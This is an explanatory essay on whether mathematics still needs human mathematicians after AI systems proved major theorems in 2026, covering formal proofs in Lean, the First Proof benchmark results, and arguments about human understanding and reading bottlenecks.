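# Whether mathematics still needs human mathematicians when AI can prove theorems

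## Proofs, proof checkers and what AI can now prove

Mathematicians settle questions by proving the answers, and until 2026 people produced almost all the important proofs. That year AI systems, most of them from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, solved a series of famous open problems. In the most famous case, the full argument first appeared as millions of lines of computer code that nobody had read. Many mathematicians say the subject still needs people, because its aim is human understanding and someone has to check, digest and interpret what the machines produce. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a proof, how a computer can check one, and how much AI can prove.

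### Written proofs and formal proofs

A proof is an argument that starts from facts mathematicians already accept and reaches a new statement by steps that allow no exceptions. One example is the proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number. A number is even if it is some whole number added to itself. So if m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), which is also a whole number added to itself. Mathematicians would accept this as a complete proof, even though it rearranges the four terms without explaining why the order of adding doesn't matter.

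Research papers skip much more. Mathematicians write them for specialists, leave out whatever a specialist could fill in, and rely on theorems from other papers. Before a journal publishes a result, other specialists check the proof for flaws. For a typical proof this takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Stepan Nesterov, 2026) restates a definition of formal proof that the German mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A formal proof is a list of statements in a logical language, with no steps left out. Each statement is either one of a fixed set of logical axioms or follows from two earlier statements, as B follows from A and "A implies B". The last statement is the theorem. Checking the list is tedious but requires no insight, so a computer can do it.

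Software in which people or AI systems write formal proofs, and which checks them, goes by the name of a proof assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish formal proofs in Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, as the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* Lean's logic is richer than Hilbert's, but the principle carries over. In Lean, the argument about even numbers can look like this:

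```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The top line states that if m and n are natural numbers and both are even (assumptions labelled hm and hn), then m + n is even. The three lines under it are the proof. The two "obtain" lines use the assumptions to get numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number that, added to itself, makes m + n, and leaves the remaining algebra to "omega", a routine that does simple arithmetic automatically.

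Nobody has to trust omega. Lean expands these few lines into a complete proof with every logical step written out, and a small core program, the kernel, goes through the expansion and accepts or rejects each step. If omega has a bug, or if the author of the proof made a mistake, the expansion contains a bad step and the kernel rejects it. It makes no difference whether the author was a professor, a student or a language model. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof in just these terms: its correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. (Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, holds the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and has written more than almost anyone about AI's effect on the field.)

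The word "Even" in the example comes from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Mathlib already contains this theorem, so an experienced user would replace the three lines with a reference to it. Formal proofs of hard theorems likewise use earlier results that nobody has to prove again, but many more of them. Mathlib also contains precise formal statements of some famous conjectures. It included the Riemann hypothesis, stated without a proof, before AI proved it.

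### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old guess about how often a single distance can recur among points in a plane. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra about when a polynomial map has an inverse. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Adamczewski and Bloom record in *FrontierMath Erdős*. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved the stronger result, without the outside force. On 6 October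 OpenAI released 372 results at once, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Shtetl-Optimized*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. Later in October OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a basic puzzle in logic, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the formal proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 24 November, as Pagel reports, OpenAI settled a question from 1969 about how quickly the work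 of multiplying two matrices, or rectangular grids of numbers, must grow as they get larger. The exponent of this growth is exactly 9/4.

Even this list is incomplete. On 23 November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI proved it later the same day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

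Starting from Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems in mathematics, and with Claude's help, Pagel counted the famous problems solved each year since 2015. The number was about three a year through 2025, none of them solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI. The count is rough because three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia's page and one is a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which is a physical theory and not a theorem. Without that theory, the 2026 count is still about four times the usual number.

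### The First Proof tests

Companies announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve, so readers cannot work out a success rate. Tao complains that companies also often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. A group of university mathematicians began the First Proof project in February 2026 to try to supply the missing figures. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so the AI systems cannot look up the answers. The organizers still know that each problem has an answer and that it is fairly short. There have been three batches of ten problems each.

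| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | the entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | informal discussion | expert referees | expert referees, with negative marks |
| Best single system | about 6 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model | about 5 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Solved by at least one system | about 8 | 7 | 10 |

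The February batch was a trial run. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced it, tested only the last and best-defined stage of research, when someone has already settled the question and the concepts. Entrants had a week to post their answers and could use any models they liked. OpenAI judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct, and withdrew its claim to a sixth after outside experts reviewed it. Google DeepMind's system seemed to solve six. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, publicly available models solved only two in the organizers' own tests, and outsiders who combined several models solved one more after a week of work. Nobody outside the companies could say whether the gap came from better unreleased models or undisclosed human help.

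The organizers made the June test stricter, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They first tried the candidate problems on several leading models, which solved none of the ten in the final set. They then ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human input after the start. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only small repairs, and seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer. On a problem about random differential equations, one system impressed the referees with an approach unlike the human one. On another, in metric geometry, no system made real progress. The referees also noticed that the answers tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that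 a key claim follows from "standard arguments".

By October the results were much stronger. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems. It is a harness, which is software that calls several commercial models many times and checks their work, and was built by an academic team. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, for $36 in computing costs against ProofCouncil's $1,888, according to First Proof (2026), in *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark*. The other three entrants scored 4, 3 and 0. The system that scored 0 was the only one built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The system that scored 3, an Anthropic entry, declined to answer five of the questions, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). This was sensible because the test deducted marks for wrong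 answers. The writing was weaker than the mathematics, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average marks for exposition.

The problems and the marking changed from one batch to the next, so the table is not a reliable measure of progress over time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cautions against pooling the June and October scores. An answer marked "correct" could also contain small errors. The tests do show, remarkably, that by October 2026 a publicly available system could prove, within a day and without help, most of the short but new results that research mathematicians brought to it.

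AI has had much less success with problems that no person has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. To score, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Solving even two at that price would have been astonishing a year earlier, and a larger budget or a newer model might well do better. But the famous results of 2026 are a selection of successes, and AI could not yet prove whatever a mathematician asked it to.

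### Forecasts

The speed of this progress surprised nearly everyone, including people who had long thought about the subject. In a 2000 essay, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He imagined a conversation in which a computer helps a mathematician toward a proof, and he expected computers to surpass people at proving theorems by the end of the century. The forecast was bold for its time, but the change seems to have taken only a quarter as long as he allowed.

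Later forecasters had much better evidence but did worse. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* still found no single AI result that amounted to a world-beating breakthrough, and none of the mathematicians interviewed for it thought AI would replace them. The unit distance disproof came the next month. In March Tao had thought that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that had never been connected. In October, with Navier–Stokes already solved, he said on a podcast that AI still could not make headway on the hypothesis, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. The neuroscientist Tony Zador paraphrases both of Tao's remarks in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that, on the evidence so far, existing mathematics was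 enough for the proof.

Tao was hardly careless. His slides for a lecture the same month, *Math 2.0* (2026), describe AI's ability as extremely jagged and note that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. Both points are compatible with the Riemann proof, but such uneven ability makes it very hard to predict which problem AI will solve next. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner on 19 November whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. He advised the questioner not to be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved a partial result about where the zeros lie, and news of the full proof arrived the next morning.

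By then some mathematicians had stopped arguing about whether machines would overtake them. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026), who had worked with Alpöge on a related problem about fluids, recalls writing on 7 September that mathematics had reached its "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment, a reference to the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. A week later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier sceptical computer scientists would say to wake them when AI solved a Millennium Problem. Aaronson had little patience with colleagues who now wanted to raise the standard again.

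In the same post, Aaronson concedes that he does not expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs a person to prove it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the concession: "Human mathematicians are forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth." He wrote this before the Unique Games proof and two months before that of the Riemann hypothesis. The concession covers only proving theorems, which is a large part of what mathematicians do but not all of it, and leaves open what else anyone might need them for.

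## The argument that people remain needed, premise by premise

Many mathematicians would reply to Aaronson that people still have to understand what the machines prove. They rarely set out the reasoning step by step, but most versions of it come down to five premises:

1. The aim of mathematics is human understanding.
2. A correct proof does not supply this understanding by itself, even if a computer has checked it.
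3. So someone must check what the proof establishes, extract its ideas and place them in a theory.
4. Only trained people can do this.
5. Their capacity is limited, so they set the pace.

If all five premises hold, mathematics needs human mathematicians no matter how good AI becomes at finding proofs. But some are much more secure than others.

Premise 1 is a claim about values. Michael Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for it. Both echo a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly. But Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields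 medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means, to those with the reverse priorities. An AI that solves a problem has done most of what mathematicians at the problem-solving end wanted.

Premise 2 is easier to accept. David Bessis gives an early example in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. A start-up called Math Inc had used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions into 200,000 lines of Lean. The code was correct, but it had no clean definitions or general lemmas for others to build on, and when Bessis wrote, nobody had worked it into the shared library Mathlib. The example shows that correct code can be of little use to other people. It is not an example of a theorem that nobody understands, because mathematicians already understood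 Viazovska's proof. Bessis goes further and argues that a correct but unintelligible proof adds nothing to the body of mathematics. This seems too strong, because people can at least learn from such a proof that the statement is true, and Bessis concedes in the same essay that such proofs may have significant value of another kind.

Under premise 3, someone has to check that a formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Someone also has to digest the proof, turning it into ideas that people can explain, reuse and connect to the rest of the subject. According to the medallists' declaration, AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians took care of them. But premise 3 as worded would be satisfied if a machine did all of this. Only premise 4 rules that out, and it is the premise critics have attacked hardest.

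M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems yet stay incapable of explaining them (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt doubts that even the statement check will stay with people, since he sees no reason why models should not learn to do it well. Bessis, who is on the mathematicians' side, thinks there is nothing magical about the human brain and that machines will probably surpass it at every part of mathematics. In April he thought this was still some way off. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) replies directly to Doğan that mathematicians need not assume AI will never explain its proofs, and should only refuse to accept a proof until they have the explanation. That is a reasonable policy,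 but it does not require a person to write the explanation.

People who build tools now plan around premise 5. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), for example, bases its design on the assumption that generating and checking mathematics will keep getting easier, so that human attention and shared understanding become the scarce resources.

### Three senses of "necessary"

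People who argue about whether mathematics needs mathematicians often mean different things by "needs".

If the goal is for humans to understand mathematics, people are necessary by definition, just as, in Bessis's comparison, strong industrial robots are no substitute for going to the gym. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a machine that proves theorems, writes beautiful expositions of them, identifies questions that people find interesting and generates new ones. He argues that such a machine might produce answers that people value, but would not in itself produce human understanding of them. This argument needs only premises 1 and 2, and no advance in AI could refute it. But it establishes rather little, because it gives people the role of understanding mathematics without showing that anyone depends on them for anything else.

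People can also be necessary for getting correct and usable results, whatever the aim of mathematics is. An engineer who wants a reliable theorem may not care whether anybody finds it enlightening. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* reports Tao's view that engineers want textbooks and will not dig through the latest research papers. He adds that the most valuable applications come only after somebody has worked a subject into textbook form. This is a practical reason for premise 3 that does not rely on premise 1. It still requires premise 4, though, because an engineer could just as well use a textbook that a machine had written.

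Kyler Siegel, a geometer at the University of Southern California, distinguishes two types of mathematical superintelligence, which can be used to test whether people are needed in this sense. *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) summarizes the distinction. In "type 1", AI is better than people, but people and AI together are better still. In "type 2", which comes later in Siegel's framework, adding people to the AI makes no difference. People are therefore necessary for results only under type 1.

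In *Fast math/slow math*, Benjamin Antieau (2026) calls the fear among mathematicians "fundamentally economic": they worry that their students will not find jobs and that universities and funding agencies will abandon them. None of the five premises is about money, so an argument that mathematicians will still have jobs also needs the premise that somebody is willing to pay them. A government might pay because it cannot get usable results any other way. That argument relies on premises 3 and 4, and premise 5 affects how many people the government has to hire. A university might pay because it values human understanding for its own sake, as universities do with literature and history, in which case premises 1 and 2 would be enough. Antieau also points out that mathematicians are employed partly to educate scientists and engineers, so some jobs might survive even if research no longer needed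 people.

| Sense of "necessary" | Premises it requires | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| By definition of the goal | 1 and 2 | Mathematics having some other aim |
| For correct and usable results | 3 and 4 | Machines that check, explain and organize results as well as people do |
| As paid work | Either 3, 4 and 5 or 1 and 2, plus someone willing to pay | Nobody paying, or too little work to support a profession |

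People can easily confuse the claims in different rows. For example, someone may defend the need for mathematicians with the argument from definition, which is safe, and then conclude that universities should keep hiring them, even though that argument doesn't imply it.

### Tao's five stages

Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which grew out of his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, gives the most careful account of the work in premise 3. He starts from what he calls the Working Hypothesis, that AI tools will reasonably soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks, with reasonable levels of success, quality, supervision and cost. He asks readers to suppose this, whether or not they believe it or want it, so that they can stop arguing about what AI can do and ask what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Events in the following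 months made the hypothesis much easier to accept, at least for proof generation.

Tao then tries to define the goal of solving problems, and finds a flaw in each definition. Aiming to solve as many problems as possible rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of false proofs of famous conjectures. So the solutions must also be verified proofs. But nobody may understand a verified proof, including the person who prompted the AI, so it also needs a clear exposition. A clear exposition is of little use if other mathematicians ignore it, so they have to accept the result and use it in their own work. Journals, with their editors and referees, are the main way of organizing this. Even after publication, a result may stay scattered across papers in its first, clumsy form. Tao's last stage, canonicalization, means finding the right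 proof and the natural level of generality, connecting the result to related results, and putting it in textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

Under the Working Hypothesis, he expects a backlog to form at every stage after the first:

| Stage | The work | The backlog Tao expects |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Finding an argument | None |
| Verification | Confirming that it is correct | Proofs arrive faster than anyone can verify them |
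| Exposition | Writing it so that a trained reader can follow | Verified proofs pile up without a readable account |
| Publication | Refereeing and acceptance by other mathematicians | Good papers overwhelm the volunteer referees |
| Canonicalization | Working it into the definitive theory | Published proofs are too numerous to absorb |

Some of this had already begun. By August, the website that collects Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to check the proofs themselves.

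It is less clear how much of the later work has to be human. Tao grants that AI has sped up verification as well as generation, and he thinks AI writes poorly now but expects it to improve considerably. He is firmer about the last two stages, saying that acceptance by the community is "slow and human" and that canonicalization needs a broad consensus. He also does not believe that journals can do without human referees. Some of this is true by definition, since a community of people cannot accept a result without people, but that does not show that a person has to write the referee's report or find the best proof. Tao also observes that AI succeeds in mathematics because the models trained on theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries. This is a good reason to give people credit, but it does not show that the next theory will need them too.

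Tao draws a rule of thumb for publication from the stages. A result should not be published unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has formally verified it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes a more relaxed view in his reply to the medallists, published alongside Doğan's in Proofs and Prompts. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, he writes, so building on formally verified machine proofs just gives them more tools. Tao's rule applies to the people who publish a theorem, not to everyone who uses it, so the two positions are closer than they look. They do conflict over theorems that no one can explain. Nguyen, who calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", would let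 mathematicians build on those theorems at once.

Tao's list also leaves out the first step, which is coming up with the concepts, conjectures and axioms. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff (2026) objects that all five stages assume someone already has a claim to work on. Gangloff's example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could become a mathematical object, and none of the five stages covers that step.

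Bessis describes something similar from his own career. He had little trouble proving what he considers his second-best theorem. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of these definitions to settle a classical conjecture. Tao would probably accept much of this, since he chose problem solving as a case study and says theory building is at least as important and needs its own analysis. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats his five stages as a complete description of mathematics.

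If machines could not create concepts, people would be necessary for results in a way that the five premises leave out. Gangloff thinks current systems cannot create them. In his view, these systems recombine moves they have learned and search among kinds of objects that someone has already specified, so they cannot find a new kind of object however long they search. His evidence is that in nearly all the headline results from AI systems that chose for themselves what to search for, the AI found a construction or a counterexample.

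The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is also of this kind, though a person had posed that problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not, because the hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros and no single example could prove it. That proof still does not refute Gangloff, since existing mathematics seems to have been enough for it. He describes his claim as a bet he could lose, and he would lose it if an AI produced a single new concept that later proved fruitful. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects the opposite. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he predicted at the July congress that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. The same article includes the fair reply that correct proofs alone do not justify this prediction.

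### A library of every proof

In his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Litt, who works at the University of Toronto, imagines that superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof. Mathematicians can read anything in it but can never prove anything new. Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and would get to work immediately. He told Scientific American that his own job would not change at all, because the job is to try to understand things.

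With the library, nobody has to find a first proof of anything. Nobody has to verify one either if every volume contains a correct proof, though a sensible visitor would want some reason to believe that. There is also little need for exposition, because a library with every proof has the clearest proof of each theorem somewhere on its shelves, among endlessly many clumsy ones.

The visitor's first real problem would therefore be searching. Most true statements interest no one, so a list of them all would be nearly useless without some idea of what to look for. Choosing well among them would take a great deal of mathematical judgement, so the library still seems to need experts. But in *A beginning for mathematics* Litt also gives his imaginary machine good taste. It concentrates on the questions that people find interesting and explains the answers beautifully. With a machine like that as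 a guide, even the search becomes easy. That leaves the visitor to decide what they would like to understand, to read, to be confused for a while, and to talk to other people about it.

This is a lot to do, and Litt is probably right that many mathematicians would enjoy it, but it is closer to what a student does than to what most people now mean by research. The library supports the view that people are necessary by definition of the goal, but not the view that they are necessary for results, since an engineer could use a theorem from it without waiting for a mathematician to appreciate it.

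It is also uncertain whether anyone would come to the library to read. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk he gave at an OpenAI summit in August and published, Litt describes a future that mathematicians would like to avoid, in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and yet progress stalls. Universities still reward people for producing papers, so the best career strategy is "playing the slot machine for conjectures", letting an AI pick problems, solve them and check the answers. Hardly anyone reads the results, sometimes not even the author. Litt stresses that this is not a prediction, but he bases it on trends he can already see. For example, three groups had produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and two of them disclosed that AI had found theirs. AI is about equally capable in the library and in Litt's scenario. The two differ mainly in whether the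 profession rewards people for understanding the results.

### The bottleneck in numbers

Even an eager reader has only so many hours. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary stage of a process, and it limits the output of the whole. If a result counts as understood only once AI or a person has generated it, someone or something has checked it, and a person has read and grasped it, then

understood results per year = min(G, C, H ÷ h)

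where G is the number of results generated in a year, C is the number checked, H is the total number of hours that readers have, and h is the number of hours it takes to understand one result. "Min" means the smallest of the three.

In a made-up field, 100 readers can each spend 1,000 hours a year on new results, so H is 100,000. AI systems generate 1,000 results a year, 600 of them pass a check, and each takes 500 hours to understand. The readers can get through 100,000 ÷ 500 = 200 results a year, which is the field's output. If the AI systems double their production to 2,000 results, the output is still 200. If instead the reading time is halved to 250 hours, the output doubles to 400. A second halving would give the readers time for 800 results, but only 600 have passed the check, so checking would become the bottleneck.

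Reading a single proof can take a mathematician decades. Someone who reads 10 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 94 working days for a proof of 940 pages, 24 years for one of 60,000 pages, and a century for one of 250,000 pages. Such lengths are realistic in a year when one formal proof ran to millions of lines.

Ten pages a day is only an assumption, and it may be far too fast for difficult material. Antieau lists reading a single paper over several months among his favourite parts of mathematics. At one page a day, the 940-page proof would take almost four years. But nobody needs to read every page of a proof to understand it, least of all the routine parts that a computer has checked. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports second-hand that the mathematician Scott Armstrong expected people to need only some weeks to understand the AI proof under discussion in September.

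A hundred people could also share the reading and get through 250,000 pages in a year, though each would know only a hundredth of the proof. Something similar happened with the classification of finite simple groups, which Nguyen mentions. The theorem's proof takes up thousands of pages by many people, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

The formula also counts a result as understood once one person understands it. If a field needs ten people to know a result before it can teach and build on it, the output falls to a tenth. It is hard to say how many people a field needs, and *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* raises the even harder question of what it could mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

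Even with these adjustments, shortening the reading helps as long as readers are the bottleneck, while producing more proofs does not. Condensing a 250,000-page proof into a 940-page account would cut the reading time from a century to 94 days. So premise 5 is right that readers set the pace, at least if the goal is human understanding and proofs take little time to generate and check.

But the reader of an explanation need not be its author, even though mathematicians have usually been both. If the aim is human understanding, the readers have to be people, so H counts human hours. The explainer's work affects the formula only by making h smaller, and the result is the same whether a person or a machine does that work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *The fall of the theorem economy*, made the same point about proofs that no human has understood. The commenter argued that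 if superhuman AI exists, it should be easy to get it to make those proofs legible, up to the limits of what humans can take in.

The shortage of human time is a reason to want machine explainers, if they are good enough. Suppose that 10 people each need 500 hours to understand a proof, 5,000 in all. If a colleague spends 250 hours writing an explanation that halves their reading time, the total drops to 2,750 hours. If a machine writes an equally good explanation, the total is 2,500. With only one reader, the colleague's explanation saves no time overall, because writing it takes as long as the reader saves, while the machine's explanation still halves the total. Readers' limited time is therefore not evidence that people explain mathematics better than machines do, though they may turn out to. Tao's rule about publication does not require a human explainer either, since an author who had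 learned the whole proof from a machine could still give the expert-level talk he asks for.

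## What it is to understand a proof, and whether that is the aim of mathematics

There are two straightforward ways to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The slow way is to keep a running total (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on) until, after 99 additions, it reaches 5,050. The quick way is to write the numbers in a row and then write them again underneath in reverse order:

```text
  1 +  2 +  3 + ... + 98 + 99 + 100
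100 + 99 + 98 + ... +  3 +  2 +   1
```

Every column adds up to 101, because each step to the right raises the top number by one and lowers the bottom number by one. There are 100 columns, so the two rows total 10,100, and each row totals half of that, 5,050.

Both calculations prove the same fact. Jun-Yong Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, uses them to illustrate the difference between having a certificate that a result holds and understanding why it does. Someone who has only the running total must start again for each new sum, while someone who has followed the pairing can sum the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a few seconds (half of 1,000 × 1,001, or 500,500), and the odd numbers from 1 to 99 almost as fast (half of 50 × 100, or 2,500). They can also see why the trick fails for the squares from 1 to 10,000, where the first column adds up to 10,001 and the second to only 9,805.

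A third proof, by induction, falls between these two. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the right answer, 1, when n is 1. Adding the next number, n + 1, turns it into (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next n, so it holds for every whole number. This proof covers infinitely many sums at once, but a reader may still wonder where the formula came from. Lean would accept all three proofs, so premise 2, that a correct proof does not supply understanding by itself, is true even of school arithmetic. Premise 1, that human understanding is the aim of mathematics, needs much more defending.

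### Thurston's essay

Most mathematicians who defend premise 1 borrow from William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist. His *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that some mathematicians, Thurston among them, announced results before writing out full proofs. Thurston thought they had the wrong picture of the subject. In the popular picture, mathematicians start from definitions and axioms, choose statements, and look for deductions that prove or refute them. This picture doesn't explain where the questions come from. It also treats theorems as the product of mathematics, whereas Thurston thought the product was people's understanding. He compares the mistake to a beginner with a computer printing the first 10,000 primes and then finding that they didn't really want the list.

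Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative. He lists seven ways to think of it, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, and the formal definition. He remembers absorbing each one separately and then working to reconcile it with the others. The list has no natural end, and he adds a difficult entry number 37 from advanced geometry. Although the rest can be derived from the formal definition, a student who knew only that definition would be missing most of what mathematicians know about derivatives. Thurston warns that the differences between these ways of thinking tend to disappear when people translate them into formal language.

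The essay's best evidence comes from Thurston's own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared, and his assumption that other people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get some of the credit.

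When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he took a different approach, sending lecture notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people and giving many talks on the ideas behind his main theorem. Some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse.

This is about the closest anyone has come to testing premise 2 without AI. A human mathematician's stream of correct theorems seems to have damaged the field it was supposed to advance. The evidence is weak, because it is one man's diagnosis of his own career, and fields go out of fashion for many reasons. But it suggests that having too many answers and too little explanation was already a problem before AI.

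In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that understanding comes in levels. They thought Thurston was describing the level a teacher wants for students, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to develop it, and that mastery requires the detailed written proof. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the gap in the proof the following year. The experts had been right about the main ideas, but Jaffe and Quinn were also right that those ideas had not yet settled the matter.

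### Four accounts of understanding

Thurston describes understanding well but never defines it. He says it is an individual and internal matter that is hard to be fully aware of. Philosophers have tried to define it, and the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is a convenient test of their definitions.

In 2008 the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad proposed that to understand a proof is to have certain abilities, such as filling in a missing step, saying why a step is natural to try, and adapting the argument to a new problem. This fits the sum well, because a person understands the pairing proof if they can handle the odd numbers and say what goes wrong with the squares, but not if they can only repeat it. Understanding also comes in degrees on this account, as it seems to in life.

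*Beyond World Models* (2025) applies Avigad's account to a harder case, Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares. The theorem says that any prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 13, is the sum of two squares (13 = 9 + 4). Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers x, y, z for which x² + 4yz equals the prime. For 13 there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He gives a rule that pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them off, and because their number is odd, at least one must again be left without a partner. Any triple left over by this swap has y equal to z, so the prime is x² + (2y)². For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1).

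Anyone who knows some algebra can check Zagier's proof. But its first rule has three separate cases, with instructions such as replacing x by x + 2z, and nothing in the proof suggests how anyone would think of the rule. Many mathematicians verify the proof easily but struggle to understand it. On Avigad's account, this is because they can confirm each step but cannot use the idea elsewhere or say why the rule is a natural one to try. Henri Poincaré made the same complaint a century ago about readers who check each step and never see why the steps come in that order.

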